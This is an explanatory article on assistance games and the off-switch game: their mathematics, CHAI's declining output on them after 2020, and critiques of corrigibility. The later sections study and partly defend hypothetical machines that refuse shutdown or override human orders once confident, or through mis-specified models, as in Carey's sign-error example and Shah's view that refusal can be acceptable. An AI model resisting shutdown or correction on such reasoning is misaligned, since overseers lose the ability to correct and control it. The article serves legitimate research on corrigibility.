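# Why research on assistance games and the off-switch game narrowed after 2020

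## What are assistance games and the off-switch game?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. Its two players, a human and a machine, share one reward function, but only the human knows it. The off-switch game is a very small assistance game in which the machine chooses between acting, switching itself off, and letting the human decide. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell and other academics founded at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, developed these games between 2016 and 2020 while looking for a mathematical reason why a capable machine would accept correction and shutdown. AI safety researchers later turned much of their attention to language models and to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains such models on people's ratings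 of their outputs, and assistance games became a smaller part of the field.

### Reward functions and inverse reinforcement learning

A reward function assigns a number to each state or outcome according to how good it is. AI researchers usually use it in a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state with a certain probability, and the agent collects a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In planning and reinforcement learning, the reward function is given and the task is to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible, so the result can be no better than the function. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) take an example from the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. If a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, its best policy is to repeatedly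 dump the dirt and clean it up again.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) turns the task round. The input is a record of somebody's behaviour, and the output is the reward function that the behaviour seems to serve. Many reward functions fit the same record, though, and people make mistakes, so an IRL method needs an assumption about how wishes produce actions. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that a person chooses an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

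P(action) ∝ exp(λ × value of the action)

When λ is 0, the person picks at random, and as λ grows, she comes closer to picking the best action every time. In between, she makes small mistakes more often than large ones. Later papers, including *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), call such a person "Boltzmann-rational".

With this rule a machine can apply Bayes' theorem. Suppose it starts with even odds that a woman values coffee one unit more than tea or the reverse. At λ = 1, a coffee lover picks coffee 73% of the time and a tea lover picks it 27% of the time. Seeing her choose coffee once raises the probability that she is a coffee lover from 50% to 73%, and seeing her choose it again raises it to 88%. The resulting distribution over reward functions is the machine's posterior.

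Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a human who steers a robot around a grid to show it which places are valuable, and the robot did best at an intermediate λ. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what it sees. If it expects perfect behaviour, the human has no way to show which reward function is hers, because many of them predict the same best path.

### The assistance game

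An obvious plan is to learn the reward function first and then maximise it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's retrospective on a January 2019 paper, describes a naive version that people in the field discussed. The plan was to run inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on a large database of human behaviour, such as the internet, to recover human values, and then train an AI by reinforcement learning to maximise the result.

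Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed to two faults in using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn a person's reward function and then having a machine act on it. First, a machine that copies a coffee drinker's reward function will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by defining the machine's objective as reward *for the human*. The harder fault is that IRL assumes the person does the task well as if she were acting alone. Somebody who makes coffee efficiently in front of a silent robot teaches it little. The robot would learn more if she explained the steps and showed it where the spare supplies are, and if it asked what the steam button is for.

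Their remedy was to make both sides players in one game. Its parts are:

- a set of world states, *s*;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the machine;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions;
- a reward function R(*s*, human's action, machine's action; θ), which both players share and whose parameter θ only the human sees;
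- a prior probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a value of θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action, and earn the same reward. The machine does not observe θ or the reward, so it has to infer θ from the prior and the human's actions. θ can be anything that encodes the goal. *AssistanceZero* (2025) gives the example of a coding task, where θ could be a set of test cases that the program should pass.

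A small example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how assistance games differ from IRL. A human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she acts as IRL assumes, she makes two staples. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, uses the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, for a joint total of 46.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each and the total is 51. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55, whereas under the IRL assumption she does so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

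So the meaning of an action depends on what the human would have done had she wanted something else. If she makes one paperclip and one staple, the machine should draw a different conclusion if she is maximising her own output than if she is teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats this as a distinctive feature of assistance games, in which the machine updates its belief based on the human's entire policy as well as the action it observes. The framework therefore needs a model of human behaviour from the start, and everything the machine infers depends on that model.

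Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of policies is easier to compute in assistance games than in general games where each player may hold private information. General methods for those games take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. In an assistance game, θ is the only private information, so one can convert the game into a problem for a single decision-maker whose hidden state is the world state together with θ. The machine then needs to remember only its belief state, which is its current probability distribution over what it cannot observe. They warned that the converted problem can still be very hard. The conversion also assumes that somebody can program both players to follow a joint plan, which is impossible with a real human.

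The model has gone by several names. Alan Fern and colleagues had earlier studied "hidden-goal" decision processes, in which a digital assistant infers a user's goal, but they modelled the user as part of the environment, so the user had no reason to teach the assistant. The Berkeley group made the user a player in the game and called the model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Researchers later preferred "assistance game" because "cooperative" already had another meaning in game theory, as the essay *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* explains. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) treats the two names as synonyms. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell called CIRL the simplest base case of a wider class of assistance games.

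### The off-switch game

Around 2015, Russell was talking to other AI researchers about existential risk, and Hadfield-Menell later told Filan that the idea that people could simply turn a dangerous machine off kept coming up. Russell's group thought this overlooked the machine's incentives. A robot with a fixed goal needs no survival instinct to resist shutdown, since it will not reach its goal if it is off. Russell wrote "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" in slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published. In a 2015 paper on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for a system, Nate Soares and colleagues had already looked for a way to alter a machine's utility function so that it would allow shutdown. At best they could make the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

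In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016, presented at a major AI conference in 2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a machine would have an incentive to let a human switch it off, rather than merely being indifferent. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. It does not know U, but it has a probability distribution over it. It can act without consulting the human, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it, for U, or switch the robot off, for 0.

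A rational human who knows U lets the robot proceed exactly when U is not negative. Deferring to her therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is max(U, 0). Left to itself, the robot can only compare averages, and the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0), where E[U] is the expected value of U. Now max(U, 0) is at least as large as U in every possible case, and at least as large as 0. Its average must then be at least E[U] and at least 0:

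E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So deferring is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns nonzero probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. This result is closely related to a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never lowers expected utility.

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) illustrates the point with a hotel booking, and Neth (2025) retells the example in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. A robot is unsure how its owner would value an expensive room and considers all values between −40 and 60 equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, with an average value of 30, and otherwise the result is 0, so asking is worth 18. The extra 8 comes from avoiding a 40% chance of a booking worth −20 to her on average.

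The argument depends on the human's choice carrying information about U. If a random event such as lightning decided whether the robot stopped, the expected payoff from waiting would lie between 0 and the expected value of U, so it could never exceed the larger of the two. Uncertainty about the reward gives the robot a reason to wait only if it can learn from the human. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent that can learn nothing more about the reward function behaves exactly as if the average of all the candidate functions were the true one.

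The human can also make mistakes. Suppose that U is +10 with probability *p*, where *p* is at least 0.5, and −10 otherwise, and that the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e* whether the action is good or bad. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. If it defers, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so the expected value is 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e*, or 10(*p* − *e*). Deferring is therefore better than acting at once only when *e* is below 1 − *p*.

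| Probability that the action is good (*p*) | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |

A robot that is 60% sure of its plan should defer even to someone who is wrong more than a third of the time. If it is 95% sure, it should override anyone who is wrong more than one time in twenty, because it has less to learn from the same person. In a version of the hotel example where the robot believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to the human, Neth finds that the robot should book without asking if the human's error rate is above only about 1.2%.

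Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out the same trade-off for a Boltzmann-rational human and a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². They write Δ for the advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative, and find

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here the slope is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to approve as U rises, and a correction is any case in which she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if her corrections were random. The first term offsets that loss, and it is the product of how closely her choices follow the action's real value and how unsure the robot is. When σ is close to zero, so is the first term. If the robot is certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

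"The Off-Switch Game" does not treat every refusal to defer as a fault. Its example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the passenger's judgment is poor, so putting a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. Designers also cannot make a machine safe by making it as unsure as possible. In the paper's simulations, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The value fell as uncertainty rose beyond that point, and it fell faster when the robot had more actions to choose from.

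The theorem covers only one decision, and the human's button is the robot's only source of information about U. The original paper lists some of the theorem's limits. Critics have since focused on repeated decisions, fallible humans and feedback that takes time or effort to give.

### What the Berkeley group hoped to build

Russell's ambition was much broader than the off-switch result. In slides from January 2017, which the Future of Life Institute (2017) published, his stated aim was to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". *Human Compatible* sets out the programme for a general audience. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises its three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and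 the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. These correspond closely to the parts of an assistance game: the shared reward, the prior over θ, and the human's actions as evidence.

The off-switch result was meant to be a first proof that a machine built this way would be safe in at least one respect. In a passage that Neth quotes, Russell called the off switch the core of the control problem and reasoned that if people can switch a machine off, they may be able to control it in other ways too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expressed a similar hope at the end of the CIRL paper, writing that the best course is to put no specific purpose into the machine and instead to "design machines that provably converge to the right purpose as they go along".

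Much of the work planned in the 2016 papers was to extend the simple model to cover repeated decisions, errors in the assumed model of the human, and groups of people with competing aims. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied the case of one robot that serves many people. They noted that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to this case, which suggests that people may gain by misleading the robot about what they want.

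Hadfield-Menell claimed less for assistance games than the phrase "provably beneficial" might suggest. He told Filan that they were "first and foremost" an analytical tool for comparing designs and finding where they fail. He also saw near-term uses. For example, a company such as Facebook might give its recommender system richer goals than the clicks it can easily measure. For advanced systems, he thought the theory's main use at that time was to show which research was worth doing, and his top priority was better estimates of uncertainty about people's goals. He did not think that building a current system as the solution to an assistance game would meaningfully reduce existential risk, because the inference methods of the time could not track the kind of uncertainty the theory requires.

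## Did the research really narrow, and how could an explanation be tested?

In September 2020, CHAI planned more work on assistance games. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) set out a programme of games with many humans and many machines, new learning algorithms, and practical trials in products such as digital assistants. People who say that the research narrowed after that may mean that researchers published fewer papers on the games, that fewer people worked on them, that the games took up a smaller share of AI safety research, or that they had little influence on the systems companies deployed.

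One of these claims can be true while another is false. If ten people work on a subject in a field of fifty, and the field grows to five hundred while the same ten continue, the subject's share falls from 20% to 2%. The records best support the claim about share. They are weaker evidence that CHAI published fewer papers on the games, and they contain almost nothing on how many researchers worked on the games. The games already had little influence on deployed systems in 2020, so that influence could not have fallen much.

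### What CHAI published

The 2020 report covers CHAI's first four years, and the staff described their main papers in it group by group. They put twelve under headings that concern the games:

- Three are on CIRL itself: the original paper, a more efficient algorithm for solving it, and a version in which the human is unsure of her own preferences.
- Two are on off switches and obedience.
- Two are on inverse reward design, in which the machine treats the reward function that a designer wrote as imperfect evidence of the one she had in mind.
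- Five replace the perfectly rational human with more realistic models of how people decide.

Those twelve make up more than half of the 23 books and papers that CHAI singled out. The appendix lists about 180 publications, on subjects from causal reasoning to financial markets, and only about one in fifteen deals with assistance games, the centre's flagship topic. Part of the difference between these proportions arises because the appendix includes papers from CHAI's branches at Michigan and Cornell, which the selection leaves out.

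The two later reports mostly give titles without descriptions. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) claims 54 papers for the eighteen months from July 2020 to December 2021. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) claims 32 papers by student researchers for the year from May 2022. Its publication list has about 37 distinct works because it also covers faculty and affiliates.

One can compare the three reports by counting the papers that the staff grouped with CIRL, the off-switch game or assistance games. Where the staff gave only a title, a paper counts if its title shows that it is about one of these subjects. The count is 12 papers in 2020, 1 in 2022 and none in 2023.

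| Report | Period | Works listed | Papers on the games | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2016 to September 2020 | about 180 | 12 | 1 |
| 2022 | July 2020 to December 2021 | 54 | 1 | 4 |
| 2023 | May 2022 to April 2023 | about 37 | 0 | 2 |

The only clear case in 2022 is "Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning", a workshop paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues. The borderline cases that year are a paper on assisting people by increasing their control over their surroundings, a paper on measures for "safe and assistive AI", Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, and a paper that treats many kinds of human feedback as choices that reveal a reward function. That last paper is also the only borderline case in 2020. In 2023 the nearest candidates are two papers by Rachel Freedman and colleagues on learning a reward function from several teachers or from teachers with different expertise.

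The fall from twelve papers to one to none looks steeper than it is, because the periods differ in length and many of the titles don't show what the paper is about. From the titles alone, a reader would probably recognise only four of the twelve papers from 2020 as relevant: the two with CIRL in the title, "The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit" and "The Off-Switch Game". The same reader would miss "Should Robots be Obedient?" and "Inverse Reward Design". Four recognisable titles in about four years is one a year, so the thirty months in the later reports should have yielded two or three at the same rate. If papers arrive at random, one or none would appear about 30% of the time. The count therefore fits a decline, but it also fits a group that worked much as before and published fewer papers than usual for a couple of years.

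The lists are also incomplete. The 2020 paper on multi-principal assistance games by Fickinger and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Russell, is missing from both the 2020 and 2022 lists. The 2022 count is only one paper, so one more would double it.

Other details suggest that the decline was real. In the 2020 report, Russell mentioned a paper on "assistance POMDPs" that was already under review. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state of the world.) This was probably an early version of "Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning". If so, CHAI had largely finished the only paper in the 2022 list that is clearly about the games by September 2020, and neither later list contains one that was newly begun.

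In their 2020 plans, CHAI's staff asked, for instance, whether assistance-game agents could be designed to learn without a model of how the world responds, and whether a general-purpose prior over human preferences could protect a machine from errors in its assumptions. Neither question appears in the titles on the later lists. Two other topics in the plans did grow. By 2023 CHAI had a stream of papers on recommender systems and another on cooperation among several agents, but their titles do not mention assistance games. Some of the programme therefore continued as separate subjects, without the framework that had connected them.

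### What the reports say about themes

CHAI's descriptions of its work changed much less than its publication lists. Most of the research overview in the 2022 report repeats the 2020 overview word for word. It still refers to CHAI's "first four years", and for results on assistance games it cites the numbered list in the earlier report. The overview is therefore not a reliable description of the work done in 2021.

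In 2023, Russell and his staff named assistance games first among five research themes, ahead of recommender systems, adversarial robustness, cooperation among agents, and social impacts. The publication list suggests a different emphasis. Its best-known result, a simple strategy that beats superhuman Go-playing programs, belongs under robustness. Other papers estimate how recommender systems shift their users' preferences, or study offline reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns a policy only from a fixed record of past behaviour. The list also includes an article in *Nature* calling for a ban on AI weapons.

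One reason for the mismatch is that the term "assistance games" had broadened. In the 2023 report, it means the study of how AI systems can best learn from human instruction, especially imperfect instruction. Freedman's two papers fit that description, but so would much research with no second player, no shared hidden reward, and no reason for the machine to defer. By this looser definition, CHAI was still working on assistance games in 2023, although the mathematical work of 2016 and 2017 had few visible successors there.

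CHAI also had a reason to stress continuity, since its main income was gifts from donors who supported its stated aim. Its papers are better evidence of what its researchers spent their time on than a theme at the top of a progress report, which is good evidence of what the centre wanted to be known for.

### Researchers, share and influence

CHAI kept recruiting. The 2020 report lists 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty and about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers. Russell repeated these figures in 2022, though elsewhere in the same document he recorded one new postdoc, eight new affiliates and eight new graduate students. Another three postdocs, four affiliates and two students had joined by May 2023. Several people who had built the theory left in the same years. None of the reports breaks down staff by subject, so even if the number of people working on assistance games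 had halved, these figures would not show it.

CHAI's share of the field would have dropped even if its output had stayed the same, because the rest of the field grew. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland mapped the field in August 2022 in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. The first five groups in their alphabetical table had all started between March 2021 and March 2022. These groups had roughly 50 people in total, about 35 of them at the AI company Anthropic, by an estimate marked as uncertain. Larsen and Lifland's summaries of the five groups' work mention interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained network), language models and brain-like AI, but not assistance games. They summed up CHAI's approach as "Improve CIRL" along with many other things, so informed outsiders still associated the centre with the games.

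The share was very low in later figures. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts about 800 links into research agendas. It lists five outputs for the year under "Assistance games, assistive agents" and 44 under sparse coding, an attempt to break a network's internal activity into meaningful parts. Arb Research estimated more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense" for iterative alignment, which adjusts models by optimising their outputs, but gave no staff estimate for assistance games.

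Arb Research filed one 2025 paper on the off-switch game under agent foundations and another under corrigibility, so a reader who looks only at the assistance-games entry misses them. Adding both gives seven outputs, still less than 1% of the links. The compilers describe themselves as non-specialists in nearly all of the areas and spent about two hours on each entry, up from about one for the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024). A small change between the two years could reflect the extra hour, but a gap between five outputs and 44 is too wide for the extra hour to explain.

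The surveys have no baseline, because nobody counted the field in the same way in 2017 or 2018, when it was much smaller and CHAI was one of its larger academic centres. We can still infer fairly safely that the share fell, because so many new groups arrived and the 2025 figure was very low.

Russell wrote in 2020 that CHAI was "in only the first phase" of making its model practical. He thought most AI researchers would keep using fixed objectives until somebody showed convincingly that uncertain ones could replace them in practice. The report lists recommender systems, personal robots and financial advisers as possible targets, but names no product that a company had built on an assistance game. The ideas did spread through books. The 2020 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, which nearly 1,500 universities used, contains most of the technical material, and *Human Compatible* came out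 in Chinese, Korean, Japanese, Turkish and Ukrainian. By the end of 2021, many more people had heard of the theory than in 2017, but CHAI listed fewer papers that developed it.

Citations are a poor guide for a similar reason. A paper can cite "The Off-Switch Game" in a sentence about why shutdown matters and then do something unrelated. A paper extends the work only if it keeps the core of the model, such as a reward that only the human knows or a machine that can choose to defer, and then changes an assumption, solves a harder case or tests the result. As a rough indication of the proportions, the 2020 report lists 519 citations across all of Hadfield-Menell's papers, of which 27, or about one in twenty, were "highly influential", a label that the search engine Semantic Scholar gives to citations that appear to matter to the citing paper. Citations to the 2016 and 2017 papers could therefore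 rise while fewer people build on them.

### Three tests for an explanation

People have blamed the decline on limits of the theory, on language models, on RLHF, on the difficulty of handling uncertainty in large networks, on money and careers, and on Russell's policy work. All of these explanations are plausible, so plausibility alone is weak evidence for any one of them. Three checks can help distinguish them: whether the proposed cause came before the decline, whether people who left this research name it as a reason, and whether the research revives once the cause is gone.

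**Timing.** A cause must come before its effect, so testing an explanation requires a date for the decline. Of the twelve papers in the 2020 report, three or four appeared in each year from 2017 to 2019, and only one in the first nine months of 2020. These counts and the gap in the later lists suggest that the change at CHAI came around 2020. Researchers usually choose a topic a year or more before the paper appears, so some of the decisions behind the decline may go back to 2019. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, too late to have started the decline, though it may have deepened it. Because the numbers are small, a single missing paper could move the date by a year. Timing can therefore rule out a cause that came several years too late, but it cannot settle the order of two events in 2020 and 2021.

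Researchers who left can say why, and those who stayed can say what held them up. Their testimony is most useful when they gave it at the time or when it goes against their own interest. Hadfield-Menell's admission to Filan that existing inference methods were weak is useful because he had helped build the theory and had no reason to disparage it. Recollections from years later are weaker evidence. People who moved to a successful line of research tend to remember good intellectual reasons for moving, and few like to say in public that they moved for the money. Those who write retrospectives are also a small and unusual sample of the people who left. If several of them independently name the same obstacle, that is much stronger evidence than one vivid account.

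If an obstacle caused the decline, removing it should bring back some of the work. For example, if the games were too hard to compute, a faster algorithm should lead to new papers that use it, but it should make little difference if the theory had nothing more to offer. The handful of papers on these games in 2025 shows that research continued, but they support a particular explanation only if they relied on something that earlier researchers lacked. New funding or a new supervisor could also produce a revival.

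We cannot apply this test to a cause that is still present. Language models dominate the field more than they did in 2022, so we cannot observe what would happen without them. A partial substitute is to compare researchers the cause affected with researchers it did not. For example, Russell's meetings with officials might have slowed his own students, but they can hardly explain why researchers at other universities did not start working on assistance games.

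All three tests are harder to use because so much happened at once. In 2020 the pandemic sent CHAI's researchers home from a building that its students valued for informal contact, which the usual explanations leave out. Hadfield-Menell and Shah took jobs elsewhere at about the same time. New safety groups began hiring in the spring of 2021, Russell delivered the BBC's Reith Lectures that November, and ChatGPT followed a year later. Several of these events probably reinforced one another, since progress in language models attracted money and recruits, who then worked on language models. Nearly every explanation therefore roughly fits the dates. Choosing between them requires cases where they predict different things, such as a researcher who had secure funding and still stopped working on assistance games, or one who moved to language models and applied assistance games to them.

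## Had the theory reached its limits before language models took over?

The two central results, on CIRL and on the off switch, date from 2016. Three of the main objections appeared in 2017, more than a year before OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. Researchers therefore knew about limits of the theory well before CHAI's output on the games fell around 2020, so those limits could have contributed to the decline. It is harder to say whether they were serious enough to end the work. Most of the objections have replies, and several critics expected someone to solve the problems they had found.

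### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described the problem of fully updated deference on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. In the off-switch game, the robot lets the human decide because she knows something about the reward that it does not. But a capable robot can learn what she knows by observing her, and then act on that knowledge better than she could. Once it has learned everything it can from her choices, an order to stop gives it no new information, and it has no more reason to obey than a machine with a fixed goal.

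In the earlier example with fallible humans, a robot that is 60% sure of its action should defer to a person who is wrong 10% of the time. If watching her makes it 95% sure, it should override her, even though its goal hasn't changed and its reasoning is sound.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as MIRI's attempt to convince CHAI that CHAI's agenda would not work. The essay illustrates it with a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The machine is unsure which colour that is, so it can learn from people. But if all its hypotheses are about colours, nothing people do will teach it that they don't want the paperclips.

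In Yudkowsky's own example, too, the machine assigns zero probability to what people really want. Defenders of assistance games replied that this is a separate problem. Everybody agrees that the machine's prior must include the true reward function. Such a prior is easy to describe, for instance one that covers every possible computer program, though computing with it may be infeasible. If the prior includes the true reward function and the machine models human behaviour correctly, then once it has finished learning, it knows what people want and will refuse an order only when obeying would be bad for them.

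Rohin Shah, who had worked on assistance games at CHAI, accepted that such a machine would sometimes refuse to switch off and saw nothing wrong with it. A toddler in a rage may wish his parents dead, but parents who care about him will not grant the wish. Shah also answered the complaint that the machine ends up maximising a fixed reward. He argued that people fear fixed rewards because they expect to get them wrong, and that an assistant would take great care to get this one right. If it had a billion years to act, spending a thousand of them on study would reduce what it could achieve by about a millionth. The study would be worthwhile if it had a better than one-in-a-million chance of doubling the result.

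Contributors to the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* expressed similar views. One agreed that uncertainty matters only while there is still something to learn, but the problem of fully updated deference was described there as not very compelling.

The two sides wanted different things from corrigibility. Many people convinced by Yudkowsky's argument thought nobody would manage to write a learning procedure that arrives at exactly the right values. They wanted a machine that accepts correction, as protection in case the learning goes wrong. A machine that stops deferring once it is sure doesn't offer that protection, because it can be sure and wrong. The dispute was therefore about what an assistance-game machine does when its designers have made a mistake.

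### Errors that the machine cannot see

Carey (2017) worked through such a case in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A human gives orders, and a machine decides whether to follow them. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the machine calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

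A machine with the sign error assigns the risky action a value of 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the action whatever the human says and whatever it has learned about θ. The human loses 50 in the 5% of games where the error is present and θ is 1, which lowers her average payoff over all games by 2.5. She gains at most 2 in each of the other 95%, which raises the average by at most 1.9, so she loses overall however well she plays.

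An off switch does not help the human, because the faulty machine expects a gain from carrying on and ignores the order to stop. Carey then considered a machine with a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders. The human can ask this machine for the safe action and press the switch if it starts on the risky one. She then earns 1 in the 90% of games without the error and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. The rule brings no improvement if the machine can find a way to avoid the switch.

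Two obvious fixes also fail. If the machine earns a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly. If shutting down earns it exactly what it expected from carrying on, it will avoid the switch for any small benefit, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

The off-switch theorem does not cover these cases because it assumes the machine has the correct posterior. A machine with the wrong reward formula or the wrong prior never reaches the correct posterior, however much it observes. To be safe, it would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and Carey called Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values "quite intractable". He recommended a small, separate shutdown module that programmers could verify on its own and that would still work if the rest of the system were badly wrong. He concluded that such a system looked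 quite feasible within the CIRL framework.

CHAI's own researchers had studied similar errors a few months earlier. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that follows every order with one that infers the human's preferences from her orders and acts on them. They proved that the best robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. If she makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model of her can do better by sometimes disobeying, and the more mistakes she makes, the more it eventually gains.

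Simply following orders can work better when the robot's model of the human's preferences is wrong. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the human cared about ten features of each action. A robot whose model left out some of these features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but it still eventually outperformed the robot that always followed orders.

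A missing feature is dangerous because it can lead the robot to disobey an order to stop. Suppose the robot scores actions on two features, and the three available actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The middle action could be "stop", and no way of weighting the features makes it strictly the best. If the human orders it for a reason outside the robot's model, the robot can find no preference that explains the order, and it does something else.

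Milli and colleagues suggested a test for this kind of error. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks how often its own method would have led it to follow the human's first order. With a good model, the method they favoured follows a first order nearly every time, so a low rate suggests the model is wrong, and the robot then keeps obeying. In their simulations, a trial of ten orders was enough to improve results for robots whose models were missing features. They concluded that designers should "err on the side of obedience" for the time being.

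A test of this sort can catch only the errors that its own assumptions allow for. Carey constructed an example of a robot that would pass such a test and still be dangerous. Its software treats two different actions as one, and whenever it chooses that action, it performs the worse of the two. During the test it predicts the human's orders perfectly because it cannot tell the actions apart. Afterwards it keeps doing the wrong thing indefinitely, and if the better action was shutting down, it never shuts down.

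This work did not drive people away at once. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, cites Carey's result as a reason to study corrigibility further. A researcher who advised on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* wrote in a comment that Carey's paper had not led people to give up on CIRL, since any method can fail if implemented wrongly. The researcher added that, as far as they knew, the inventors of CIRL had never claimed that it solved corrigibility under Carey's conditions.

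Shah went further, conceding that assistance games might leave very narrow safety margins, because a slightly wrong model of human behaviour could produce a slightly wrong reward function, which might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He was not certain of this, because there is a great deal of evidence that people do not want to be murdered, and only a strange model would miss it. A critic answered that a machine might have to judge distant futures from people's everyday actions, and that hardly anyone spends the day working towards the future they would most like to see. Shah agreed that Boltzmann rationality would be a poor model of people's muscle movements, but he expected any realistic system to learn from what people say as well.

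If narrow margins had been the only objection, Shah would still have wanted a large part of the field to work on assistance games while others looked for something safer. He didn't work on them himself mainly because he expected advanced AI to come from deep learning, and he thought assistance games were a poor fit for it.

### Preferences and biases

Shah's hope depends on finding a good enough model of how people's wishes lead to what they do and say. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that nobody can learn such a model from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees the behaviour and has to infer both from it.

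A woman who always chooses coffee over tea may like coffee and choose what she likes, dislike coffee and perversely choose whatever she likes least, or have no preference and pick coffee automatically. All three explanations predict the same choices, so watching her for longer cannot decide between them. In general, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner, meaning a way of turning preferences into actions, that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This theorem also applies to speech, because saying "I like coffee" is itself behaviour that some planner could produce from any reward function.

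A machine that acts on its guess could do very badly, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists usually do, does not help with this sort of ambiguity. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The odd accounts of the coffee drinker are about as short as any explanation can be, since they need little more than a list of what she does. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so comparing lengths cannot even establish whether she likes coffee or hates it.

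The true account is probably longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include the size of that effect for each product. This part of the case is weaker than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann offered it as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support, and their other results on simplicity hold only for "reasonable" programming languages.

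Assistance games avoid the ambiguity by assuming a planner from the start, such as Boltzmann rationality, which rules out the perverse coffee drinker by definition. But observation alone cannot confirm that the assumption is right, and Carey's and Milli's results show how badly a machine can behave when the assumption is wrong.

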